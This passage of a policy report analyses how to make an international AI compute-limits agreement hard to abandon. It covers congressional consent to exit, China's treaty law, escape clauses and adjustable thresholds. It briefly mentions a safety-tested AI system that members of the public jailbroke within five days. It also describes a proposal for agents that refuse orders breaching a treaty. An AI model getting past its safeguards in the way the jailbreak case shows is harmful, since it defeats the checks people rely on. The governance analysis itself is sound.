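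The last part would require a vote before the United States could leave. The NATO law of 2023 provides much of the wording, but an AI statute would also need to stop the president from suspending performance and authorise a lawsuit in advance. It would have to cover amendments too, because they take effect once the council's members agree. Otherwise, a president who disliked the limits could, with Beijing's agreement, raise the thresholds until they restricted nothing, without withdrawing. Congress could require its consent to any amendment that ended a main duty and leave routine technical updates to the agency.

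American AI policy has so far relied on executive action, which can be reversed quickly. In 2023 President Biden used an executive order to make companies report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In 2026 the administration again used executive action to limit frontier models, then reversed the limits within weeks. Those limits may have been mistaken, and quick reversal is an advantage when a policy turns out to be wrong. But a foreign government would have had no reason to make a lasting concession in return for them.

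### Comparing two agreements

The exit-risk model can compare a sole executive agreement with one backed by a statute. Suppose a president wants to leave in 20% of years because limits on AI are so contested. Under the sole executive agreement, nothing stops the president from leaving, so the yearly risk of exit is 20%.

For the statute-backed agreement, suppose that Congress would consent 40% of the time (q = 0.4) and that the president would bypass 30% of refusals (e = 0.3). The yearly risk is then

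h = 0.20 × [0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3] = 0.116, or 11.6%

The chance that the agreement lasts five years rises from 33% to 54%. This is a useful gain, but a partner would still face nearly even odds of an exit in that time.

The comparison depends on how much warning the partner gets. The last column assumes that an exit does the partner 10 units of harm if it comes by surprise and 2 if the partner has a full year to prepare, and that a vote in Congress always gives that much warning. It shows the chance of each kind of exit in a year when the agreement is still in force, multiplied by the harm that exit would do.

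| Agreement | Yearly exit risk | Chance of lasting five years | Expected yearly loss to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole executive, exit by surprise | 20% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Sole executive, a year's notice always honoured | 20% | 33% | 0.40 |
| Statute-backed, but bypass comes by surprise | 11.6% | 54% | 0.52 |
| Statute-backed, a year's notice always honoured | 11.6% | 54% | 0.23 |

On these numbers, the partner does slightly better with a sole executive agreement whose notice period is always honored than with a statute that a president can sometimes bypass without warning. A negotiator who can get only one of the two protections should therefore prefer a reliable year of warning to a vote on exit.

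It is hard to make the notice reliable, because a president who can withdraw alone can also announce an exit and let companies restart the next day. If presidents honoured the notice only half the time, the expected loss under the sole executive agreement would be 1.20, more than twice the loss under the statute. They would have to honour it about 93% of the time for the agreement to match the statute.

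A statute can also slow down a president who bypasses it. Companies would still need licences for large training runs after an unlawful exit, and some would hesitate to break a criminal law that the next administration might enforce. If this halved the loss from a surprise exit to 5, the expected loss in the third row would fall to 0.34. The statute would then be better than a sole executive agreement, even one whose notice requirement was perfectly honoured. The result depends on whether the licensing rule covers government projects, because a president ready to defy the exit rule might move the work into a federal laboratory.

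### Whether Congress would pass it

Some of the domestic machinery has supporters in both parties. In September 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It does not appear to have become law and will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes by then. The bill would give a federal agency experience examining frontier models, although requiring tests before release is a much weaker rule than forbidding training.

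The Senate has also shown it can resist the industry on AI. In July 2025 it voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that vote kept existing powers in place. A statute for an international agreement would have to create new powers and survive a filibuster, which would take Republican votes even with the Democrats' new majorities.

Public opinion on AI is less divided between the parties than opinion on most subjects. A Gallup survey in spring 2025 found that 88% of Democrats, and 79% of Republicans and independents, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

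These polls suggest that cross-party support is possible, but they are a poor guide to how people would respond to an actual agreement. Gallup asked about rules in general, not whether Chinese inspectors should enter American data centres or whether a president should need permission to leave. Support could fall once opponents described those terms, and it could split by party once a president took a side. Much has also happened in AI since the 2025 polls.

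### The case against entrenchment

Insisting on a statute could prevent any agreement. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist. When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would probably not exist if China had demanded an act of Congress.

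A failed Senate vote can do more damage than no vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 48 votes to 51, far short of the two-thirds it needed. The treaty cannot enter into force without the United States, and no president has since won Senate approval for it. China signed it on the same day as the United States in 1996 and has not ratified it either. The United States still kept to an informal halt on nuclear tests for more than two decades after the vote. A president without the votes for an AI treaty might reasonably prefer a working political commitment to a public defeat that showed Beijing how little support the policy had.

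Other critics think binding limits on AI are unwise in any form. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says cyberattackers are already using (AsiaOne). On this view, a law that makes limits hard to abandon only prolongs a bad policy. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and some useful AI capabilities, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They think the danger of superintelligence outweighs all this, but someone who considers that danger much smaller will reach the opposite conclusion.

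Cheating is a more specific worry, because the draft bans some research as well as large training runs and acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape detection. If China cheated secretly, an American president might have intelligence that he could not show to Congress in time to win a vote. China's legislature is not an independent check on its leaders, so requiring a vote would constrain the United States more than China, which makes the problem worse. Congress could let the president suspend the limits for a short, fixed period after certifying a serious breach, and require a vote to extend the suspension. A president who wanted to leave could use that exception as a pretext, so the statute would have to define a breach narrowly and let selected members of Congress see the evidence.

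A law could also preserve the wrong limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, and they expect better methods to produce more capable systems with the same amount. Any figure Congress wrote into law could soon be too strict or too lax. This is a good reason to keep the figure out of the statute, but a weaker reason to let a president withdraw from the agreement unilaterally.

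The United States could also begin with an informal agreement and move to a formal one later. MIRI imagines the two countries starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other about major training runs and test ways of verifying limits before agreeing to them. The incident channel announced in September resembles one of these early steps, none of which needs a vote on exit. Requiring such a vote becomes worth the political effort when a partner has to do something it cannot reverse, such as destroying chips. China could wait to take that step until Congress had passed the statute, and the United States could ask for safeguards of equal value in return.

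## China and other AI states whose legislatures do not check the executive

An act of Congress could make it harder for a president to abandon an AI agreement. Chinese law already has a broader rule requiring a legislative vote to leave any important treaty. The rule gives foreign partners little protection, because the Communist Party controls both the government that would propose an exit and the legislature that would approve it.

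### China's procedure for leaving a treaty

China's constitution gives the power to ratify and end treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. China's 1990 law on treaty procedure sets out the details and divides agreements by importance.

| Kind of agreement | Who decides on joining and leaving |
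|---|---|
| Peace, friendship, border and extradition treaties; agreements that conflict with Chinese law; any agreement whose parties require ratification | The Standing Committee |
| Other agreements that need government approval | The State Council, China's cabinet |
| Agreements between ministries on their own business | Usually the ministry |

The right-hand column applies to leaving treaties as well as joining them because Article 19 requires withdrawal to follow the same procedure as conclusion. American law has no such provision, and the South African court that blocked an exit from the International Criminal Court in 2017 had to infer such a rule from the constitution.

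Negotiators can therefore influence which Chinese body would decide on an exit. If an AI agreement requires ratification, the Standing Committee decides on both joining and leaving. If a multilateral agreement lets members "accept" it instead, the State Council can decide alone.

Important treaties go to the party leadership before either body. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report any treaty that affects vital national interests to the party's Central Committee before concluding it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). Under Article 19, exit from such a treaty would presumably also go to the party first.

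In *Main Contents of China's Treaty Procedure Law*, the Korea Legislation Research Institute observes that China seems to follow its treaty procedure, at least formally, but its congress has no opposition. The official role of the eight smaller parties is to take part in politics under Communist leadership. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, the Standing Committee adds no separate veto. The chance that it consents to exit (q) is close to 1, so China's yearly risk of exit is roughly p, the chance that its leaders want to leave.

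The committee approves almost everything, but in April 1999 a change to the highway law involving a road tax fell one vote short of a majority. It passed six months later. That vote is weak evidence that the committee would refuse the leadership over a major security agreement. Viktor Orbán's majority in Hungary was about as obedient, but Hungarian voters could replace it before the exit took effect.

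### A clean record on exit

The missing veto matters less if p is low, and China's record at first seems reassuring. *On the Unilateral Withdrawal from International Treaties* (Bu 2018) reports that, as of 2018, the People's Republic had never left a treaty on its own initiative. China even let its 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union run until the term ended in 1980, years after the two countries had become enemies.

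That example also shows that formal membership can mean little. More recently, China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea but stayed in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which the tribunal acted. A government that can ignore an unwelcome duty has less need to withdraw, so its treaty partners should worry more that it will fail to comply than that it will leave.

The reluctance to leave may not last either. Bu urges China to stop treating exit as shameful, to use it when a treaty conflicts with core national interests, and to write more detailed domestic rules for it.

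### Elites who can punish a leader

Even if the legislature cannot restrain China's leaders, other powerful people might. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocrat's threats are credible under three conditions: insiders can coordinate to punish the leader, they think worse of a leader who backs down than of one who never made the threat, and foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable. The Soviet Union after Stalin fits these conditions. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 once they had won the support of the secret police, and nearly all of them kept their posts.

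Weeks tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by checking whether the threatened state responded with military action. A state that believes a threat should resist less often. After controls for power, distance, alliances and the subject of the dispute, the estimated chance of resistance was about 27% when the threat came from either a democracy or a single-party regime. It was 37% for military regimes, 44% for new democracies and 48% for personalist regimes, in which one leader controls the security services and access to high office. The results held when Weeks left out China.

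Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez examined cooperation more directly in 2014, using records of everyday dealings between governments. They found that single-party regimes tended to cooperate more than personalist and military ones, and connected this to differences in leaders' accountability, their freedom to change policy and how much outsiders can observe. More than twenty international financial institutions now consist largely or entirely of authoritarian states, which shows that autocracies can cooperate.

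Both findings would favour China if it were still a typical single-party state. But it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and in October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. Such purges suggest Xi Jinping can punish insiders more easily than they can punish him, which moves China towards Weeks's personalist category.

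Elites may also judge a broken promise differently from an empty threat. An elite that despises a leader for backing down in a crisis might applaud one who abandons an agreement that was holding the country back. Elite pressure would protect an AI agreement only if powerful people in Beijing thought that keeping it served China's interests.

Keeping a promise sometimes helps a leader stay in office. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff 2018) found this for investment treaties, which limit a government's freedom to seize foreign investors' assets. These treaties help autocratic leaders stay in office more than they help democratic ones, because they improve the investment climate more where investors had less protection to begin with. A limit on AI offers no such obvious reward, since it would cost Chinese companies money and its main benefit would be the absence of a disaster.

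### Long tenure and the risk at succession

Xi has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, and the American presidency has changed parties three times since then. A leader who expects to stay for years will himself face the later consequences of breaking a promise, and partners learn what to expect from him.

In the earlier election example, the yearly risk of exit rose from 2% to 34% in the first year of each later presidential term, which gave an American agreement a 37% chance of lasting ten years. If a Chinese leader stayed in office throughout and the yearly risk remained 2%, a Chinese agreement would have an 82% chance of lasting that long. A single succession, with the same 34% risk in the new leader's first year, would reduce that chance to 55%.

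No election fixes the date of that succession, and Xi, who is 73, has no obvious successor, so a partner cannot time its concessions around his departure as it could around an American election. A successor from the same party might keep much the same supporters, but a contested succession could bring in a leader with different ones. Leeds and colleagues linked that kind of change to abandoned alliances in nondemocracies.

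Long-serving leaders do not always keep their promises. Mao was in power both when China signed its alliance with the Soviet Union and when the alliance collapsed.

### Other states that matter

Several other countries could help or undermine an AI agreement through their chips, computing power or models. In most of them, the executive can probably withdraw from a treaty on its own.

| State | Why it matters | Can the executive leave alone? |
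|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI research and model testing | Usually, unless leaving would change domestic law |
| Netherlands | The most advanced chipmaking machines | No, parliament must approve |
| Germany | Components for those machines | Generally yes |
| Japan | Chip materials and equipment | Apparently; it left the whaling convention in 2019 without a vote in parliament |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Probably; the constitution requires consent to join major treaties but does not mention leaving |
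| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Data centres and the energy to run them | Yes, their advisory councils have no veto |

A country's rules for joining treaties are a poor guide to its rules for leaving them. Since 2010 the House of Commons has been able to block ratification by voting against a treaty, as Cope and colleagues note, though the British government doesn't need a vote in favour. No similar general rule covers withdrawal. An AI agreement that admitted only states whose legislatures could independently veto exit would exclude most of the countries it needed.

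### If only the United States binds itself

If Congress passed a law requiring its consent to leave an AI agreement, while China's leaders could leave whenever they liked, the United States might be worse off because it would have given up a bargaining tool that China kept. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) argue in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that withdrawal is often a last attempt to negotiate change after other methods have failed.

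Bu gives an example of how well a threat to leave a treaty can work. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The day before the exit was due to take effect, it suspended the decision after obtaining a joint statement with the United States that opposed the use or threat of force, including nuclear weapons. China could make a similar threat over an AI agreement more convincingly than an American president who needed Congress's consent to withdraw.

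The other answer is that a state that binds itself can get more in return for its promises. Cope and colleagues suggest that countries with strict domestic rules on treaties may obtain better terms, although they did not test this. In the earlier partner example, the strongest exit vote raised the expected ten-year benefit of an agreement from 5.9 to 8.5. China should then be willing to concede up to 2.6 more for the same American promise. If bargaining split that gain equally, the United States would benefit overall as long as the flexibility it gave up was worth less than 1.3.

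How much flexibility the United States would really lose depends on what China does.

| China's conduct | Does the consent rule hurt the United States? |
|---|---|
| It keeps the agreement | Only if the United States wants to leave for another reason |
| It leaves openly | No, if the statute then releases the United States automatically |
| It cheats and nobody notices | No, because a president who was free to leave would not know to do so |
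| It cheats, and the president knows but cannot persuade Congress | Yes |

The last case is the most serious and the main reason to give the president the short emergency power suggested earlier. The first case could also matter, for example if a third country outside the agreement began to catch up. But the consent rule does not make the United States more vulnerable to undetected cheating, which is probably the most common fear about an agreement with China. Inspections address that danger regardless of what American law provides.

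Equal legal rules would not make states equally reliable. In the earlier comparison of two AI agreements, a law requiring Congress's consent to withdrawal cut the risk of American exit from 20% to 11.6% a year. If China's leaders wanted to leave in only 8% of years, the law would narrow the gap between the two countries, but the United States would still be more likely to leave. If the Chinese figure were 25%, China would be more likely to leave even without the law. The law would then widen the gap, and the United States should demand much more in return.

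The case for binding the United States alone therefore depends on getting a concession from China in return. If Congress passed the statute before the negotiations, China would get the benefit without conceding anything. Congress could instead make the restriction take effect only once China had taken a specified step, such as opening its largest data centres to inspectors.

### What can replace a domestic veto

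With inspections and other forms of verification, states don't have to trust what a government reports about its own conduct. These methods work as well on China as on the United States, because they don't depend on who controls the legislature. They can also give early warning of an exit, for instance if inspectors see a company moving chips out of a monitored site. But they can't stop a government that has decided to leave openly. Inspections that reveal enough to reassure a rival may also expose military or commercial secrets, which makes both sides reluctant to admit inspectors.

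When countries rely on each other for supplies, each can punish the other for leaving a treaty. Chinese AI companies have depended on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, while American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports. Within weeks it suspended them for a year in a deal under which Washington suspended an expansion of its own export controls, and neither government needed a legislative vote to do so.

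This restraint weakens as each country builds its own supplies, which both are trying to do. A government can also cut off supplies over an unrelated dispute, such as Taiwan, and so end a working AI agreement. The switches in MIRI's draft, which would let each country disable the other's chips, would be harder to escape but riskier.

Staged steps limit how much either side can lose at once. Let G be what a state would gain by taking all its partner's concessions and then leaving, V the value it expects from continued cooperation, and n the number of equal steps. The state has reason to continue only if

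G/n < V

If G is 12 and V is 4, the agreement needs at least four steps. After the last step, it must still offer each side enough to make staying worthwhile. Some gains from AI may also be impossible to divide. If one training run could produce a decisive lead, a state might gain most of G by cheating once, however many steps the agreement has.

The newest proposal would put the restraint into the AI systems themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that carry out their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse a government's order to attack another treaty member's power grid or to conduct forbidden AI research. The proposal builds on methods that companies already use to train models to follow written principles. The paper also considers how agents should interpret a treaty, either by the Vienna Convention's general rules or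 with help from a special tribunal, and argues that a state should be legally responsible for what its agents do.

Such agents would replace some of the officials who might otherwise carry out an unlawful order. That could be especially useful in a country where no court or legislature can stop the order. Breaking a treaty would also become more awkward as governments relied more on agents, because people or other software would have to take over the forbidden tasks.

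The proposal depends on agents that refuse reliably, even when a user disguises the purpose of a task, and it leaves open whether training can produce them. It also focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves aside those of private companies, although companies do much of the training that an AI agreement would limit. A government that wanted to race ahead could retrain its agents or switch to unrestricted ones, so its partners would still need inspectors to find out which agents it was using.

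## Keeping an AI agreement adaptable while making exit hard

An agreement that is easy to leave attracts more members and lets them correct mistakes, but it gives each member less reason to rely on the others. Making exit hard makes the agreement more dependable, but some governments may then refuse to join, and those that do join may be stuck with a rule that no longer works. AI makes the choice harder because a technical limit can become outdated within a year or two. Negotiators can ease the trade-off by making membership hard to end while leaving the technical limits easier to change.

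### What exit and escape clauses do

Helfer argues in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that exit clauses make joining a treaty less risky and can persuade states to accept more demanding duties. Very strict exit terms can lead states to refuse to sign, or to break the treaty when it becomes more burdensome. Helfer also argued in 2005 that lawful exit can support cooperation, since a government that announces its departure and accepts scrutiny shows more respect for the rules than one that cheats in secret.

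*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties, usually requiring six or twelve months' notice. Members of an AI agreement might be tempted to cheat and might also change their minds, so the pattern described earlier suggests that its negotiators would probably want a long notice period and a long waiting period.

Making exit harder may attract members. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal, perhaps because a long period also protects each member from the others leaving suddenly. This evidence is thin because few of the agreements had such periods.

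How long a government wants a treaty to bind also depends on its partner. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded 2,536 bilateral investment treaties by how long each would bind a state that gave notice the day after ratifying. When the capital exporter was a democracy, the commitment was longer if its partner was less democratic. By the same logic, Washington would want an AI agreement to bind Beijing for a long time, but the agreement would bind Washington for just as long.

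An escape clause lets a state suspend an obligation without leaving or breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two governments that want to cooperate on trade but sometimes face sudden domestic pressure to protect an industry. In the model, an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach and more durable, provided that a state must give something up to use it.

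For example, suppose that suspending a limit is worth 1 to a government in a normal year and 8 in a crisis, and that future cooperation is worth 6. If the penalty for suspension is 3, the government complies in normal years, suspends the limit in a crisis and then returns to compliance. If the penalty is 0.5, it suspends the limit every year. If the penalty is 7, it abandons the agreement in a crisis, because the penalty exceeds the value of future cooperation.

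Trade rules partly fit this account. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used the main escape clause in the postwar trade agreement only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, because they had to compensate exporters or face retaliation. Governments used less burdensome anti-dumping measures more than 2,000 times after 1970. But Helfer cites research by Krzysztof Pelc showing that compensation came to matter little even when governments used the escape clause. Instead, governments had to prove that they met set criteria, and other members could challenge their claims.

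Arms control treaties rarely contain escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because interest groups are less likely to put sudden pressure on leaders over weapons than over trade. Limits on AI would restrict some of the world's largest companies, so in this respect they would resemble trade rules more than missile limits.

### How a fixed limit loses its meaning

A cap on training compute limits only one of the two sources of AI capability that Barnett (2025) describes. The other is more efficient algorithms, which let developers build a stronger model with the same compute.

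In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

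In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the speed of this change independently of Anthropic by placing 179 models on a single capability scale. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

The table applies the sixfold estimate to the ceiling of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement.

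| Years after the start | Compute needed to match the strongest model first allowed | Compute that a run at the ceiling would have needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

After three years, a developer that obeyed the limit could build a model that would have needed 216 times as much compute when the agreement began. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that is a gain of about 0.9 units, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 (1.60) and its later model o3 (2.51). If the agreement had begun in 2026, a permitted run in 2029 would match one that used more compute than most of that year's Claude models.

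The lower threshold would fail too. MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring only above 10^22 operations, and after about two and a half years a run below that threshold could match the strongest model first allowed. By the end of the third year, eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could do this in about 17 days. The draft would let anyone keep that many chips outside monitored facilities. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) also worried, in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, that unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models.

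These figures may overstate the problem for small training runs. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little at small scales and much more at large ones. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of progress at every scale. An agreement that restricted experiments and some research would also slow algorithmic progress. But McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

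Members may need to change what a limit measures as well as its level. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better algorithms reduce this loss, so such a limit would account for some of the progress that a compute cap misses. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code, so a company could make a model much more capable without crossing the limit.

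### Deciding when to relax the limits

A limit can also remain in force after the danger that justified it has passed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what conditions should be met before members raise a compute ceiling. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined, that some weaker states remain outside, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Finke surveyed nine comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies conditions that would show its purpose had been achieved and so end the treaty.

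Finke proposes four criteria for a condition, listed here from most to least weight. Accuracy means that the condition reflects the true level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents try to keep the limits in place. Sovereignty means that it leaves governments enough control that they do not feel driven to cheat. Verifiability means that members can agree on whether it has been met, and precedent means that similar conditions have worked before. The ratings below are Finke's own judgements.

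| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One AI project shared by all the members | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
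| Conditions that members set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in preparedness, meaning better safety research and a society more able to cope with AI, is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but it is hard to define. Members could ask a council of experts to judge the risk, but governments might disagree with the council about which dangers matter most. They could instead require AI systems to pass a safety test, but a system that passes may still be unsafe. Finke describes a system that withstood 3,000 hours of attempts to make it answer all ten harmful questions in a set. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

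The other conditions are easier to manipulate. Companies could prepare to expand once a fixed expiry date passes, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends deferring the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and be acceptable to the members. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke bases this proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Finke puts the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

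Under this plan, requiring a legislative vote on withdrawal would not stop a president from letting the agreement expire. Continuing past the fifth year requires the members to agree, so a president who opposed the limits could refuse every proposal and wait. Any five-year period includes at least one American presidential election. Congress could instruct American negotiators to accept an extension unless both houses voted against it, but that instruction might face constitutional objections. It would be safer for the agreement itself to keep the existing limits in force until the members replace them.

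Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main worry is that an outsider could suddenly acquire enough chips to compete with the members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Only 28% of the notice periods that Koremenos and Nau studied were four months or less. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

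A four-month notice period protects members from an outsider but not from each other. In the earlier example, a country needed nine months to restart its AI programme, so four months' notice would leave it five months behind a partner that was ready to restart at once. A president who took office on 20 January could give notice that day and be free of the limits by late May. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice. Members could keep the longer period for withdrawal but allow a faster, temporary suspension if an outsider began to catch up.

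### Changing the terms without leaving

The next table compares four ways of changing technical terms while membership continues.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical annex | An expert body, within limits that the agreement sets | Weeks or months | Governments could appoint loyal experts, who might loosen the rules until they restricted nothing |
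| Montreal-style adjustment | The members, by consensus or a special majority | About a year | A majority could impose costs on a minority |
| Review date | The members, at fixed intervals | Every few years | A member could demand concessions in return for renewal |
| Emergency suspension | One government at first, then its legislature | At once, for a month or two | A government could invent or exaggerate a crisis |

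An annex suits technical details, such as how to count the operations in a training run. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can approve a technical change to an annex by raising no objection within 90 days. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's list of banned chemicals in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June. But a compute ceiling is the central bargain of an AI agreement, so governments would be reluctant to leave it to experts alone. Governments could instead let experts adjust the ceiling only within an agreed range.

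The Montreal Protocol keeps such decisions with governments. A member that wants to tighten the schedule for a listed chemical must circulate its proposal at least six months before a meeting. If the members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change binds every member six months after official notification, even those that voted against it, and needs no ratification. In 2007 the members used this procedure to bring forward developing countries' phase-out of one group of chemicals from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing equipment. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

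Majority voting would work less well for AI because neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on security. If both had to agree, either could block an update, and the unchanged limit would become weaker as algorithms improved. The agreement could instead lower the limit automatically, perhaps by half each year, unless the members chose another figure. A government that wanted a higher limit would then have to negotiate for it. The automatic cut would be too strict if algorithms improved slowly, so the experts should be able to pause it for a few months while the members decided.

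Review dates give governments a regular chance to correct mistakes, but they also create deadlines that a member can exploit. Members can limit this by keeping the existing terms in force if a review fails.

Emergency suspension is the fastest design and the most dangerous. If one country leads by only six months, two months of unrestricted training could change the balance. The statute could let a president prepare to resume large training runs during a suspension, but not start them without Congress's approval. The suspension should lapse unless Congress votes to extend it. The NATO Shield Act's 30-day limit would apply the same default to withdrawals. The National Emergencies Act has no such default, so Congress can end a national emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

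The suspension also needs to carry a penalty, as Rosendorff and Milner's model implies. The agreement could let the partner suspend its own limits for the same period, and could require the suspending state to admit extra inspectors and present evidence of the emergency to the other members.

Even then, the clause might restrain the United States more than China. Helfer describes two studies of human rights treaties that let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses, and one study found no increase in their violations when they did. Autocracies committed more violations during declared emergencies. An AI agreement with China would therefore need international inspection of any suspension.

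### When another body updates American rules

The United States has particular difficulty with limits that treaty members update abroad. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, but let members agree on exemptions for critical uses. The members set the amounts for the United States in decisions at their meetings. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had broken the terms of those decisions by allowing too much new production while companies still held stocks.

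In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge. It held that the members' decisions were international political commitments and not law that American courts could enforce. The court reasoned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because it would mean Congress had let an international body make American law.

The ruling covered decisions on exemptions, not the protocol's formal adjustments, and American ozone law separately requires the EPA to respond when the members tighten their schedule. But an AI agreement could easily run into the same problem. If its council lowered the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, the United States might be obligated to its partners to enforce the new limit while American companies could lawfully keep training up to the old one.

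Congress could avoid this by making an American agency write the domestic rule. The statute would state the limit's purpose, set a range for it, and order the agency to issue a rule within, say, 60 days of an international change. The agency would have to explain why the new figure served the statute's purpose, and courts could review its decision. The rule's legal force would then come from Congress and the agency rather than the council. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a range from 10^21 to 10^24 would leave room for nearly four years of tightening.

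The agency might still miss its deadline, especially under a president who disliked the agreement. Congress could write a fallback schedule into the statute that would take effect automatically if that happened, and let outsiders sue to enforce it. Because Congress itself would have chosen the figures in that schedule, they would avoid the problem in *NRDC v. EPA*. Changes outside the range, or a switch from compute to another measure, would need a fast-track vote in Congress.

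### A mistaken rule or a lost agreement

Making exit hard reduces the risk of withdrawal, while adaptable terms reduce the risk that the agreement's limit stays outdated. The next table combines these risks, using the earlier yearly exit risks of 20% for a sole executive agreement and 11.6% for one that a statute protects. It assumes a 30% chance each year that the limit becomes outdated. An outdated limit stays that way under fixed terms, but members correct it by the following year under adjustable terms.

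| Agreement | Years in force with a sound limit, out of five | Years in force with an outdated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy exit, fixed terms | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Hard exit, fixed terms | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Easy exit, adjustable terms | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Hard exit, adjustable terms | 2.5 | 1.1 |

On these assumptions, adjustable terms alone help more than a barrier to exit alone. The barrier adds only 0.3 sound years when the terms are fixed, because the rule is outdated for much of the extra time. It adds 0.6 when the terms can change. Adjustable terms might also make presidents less likely to want to leave, since the government could correct a bad limit instead.

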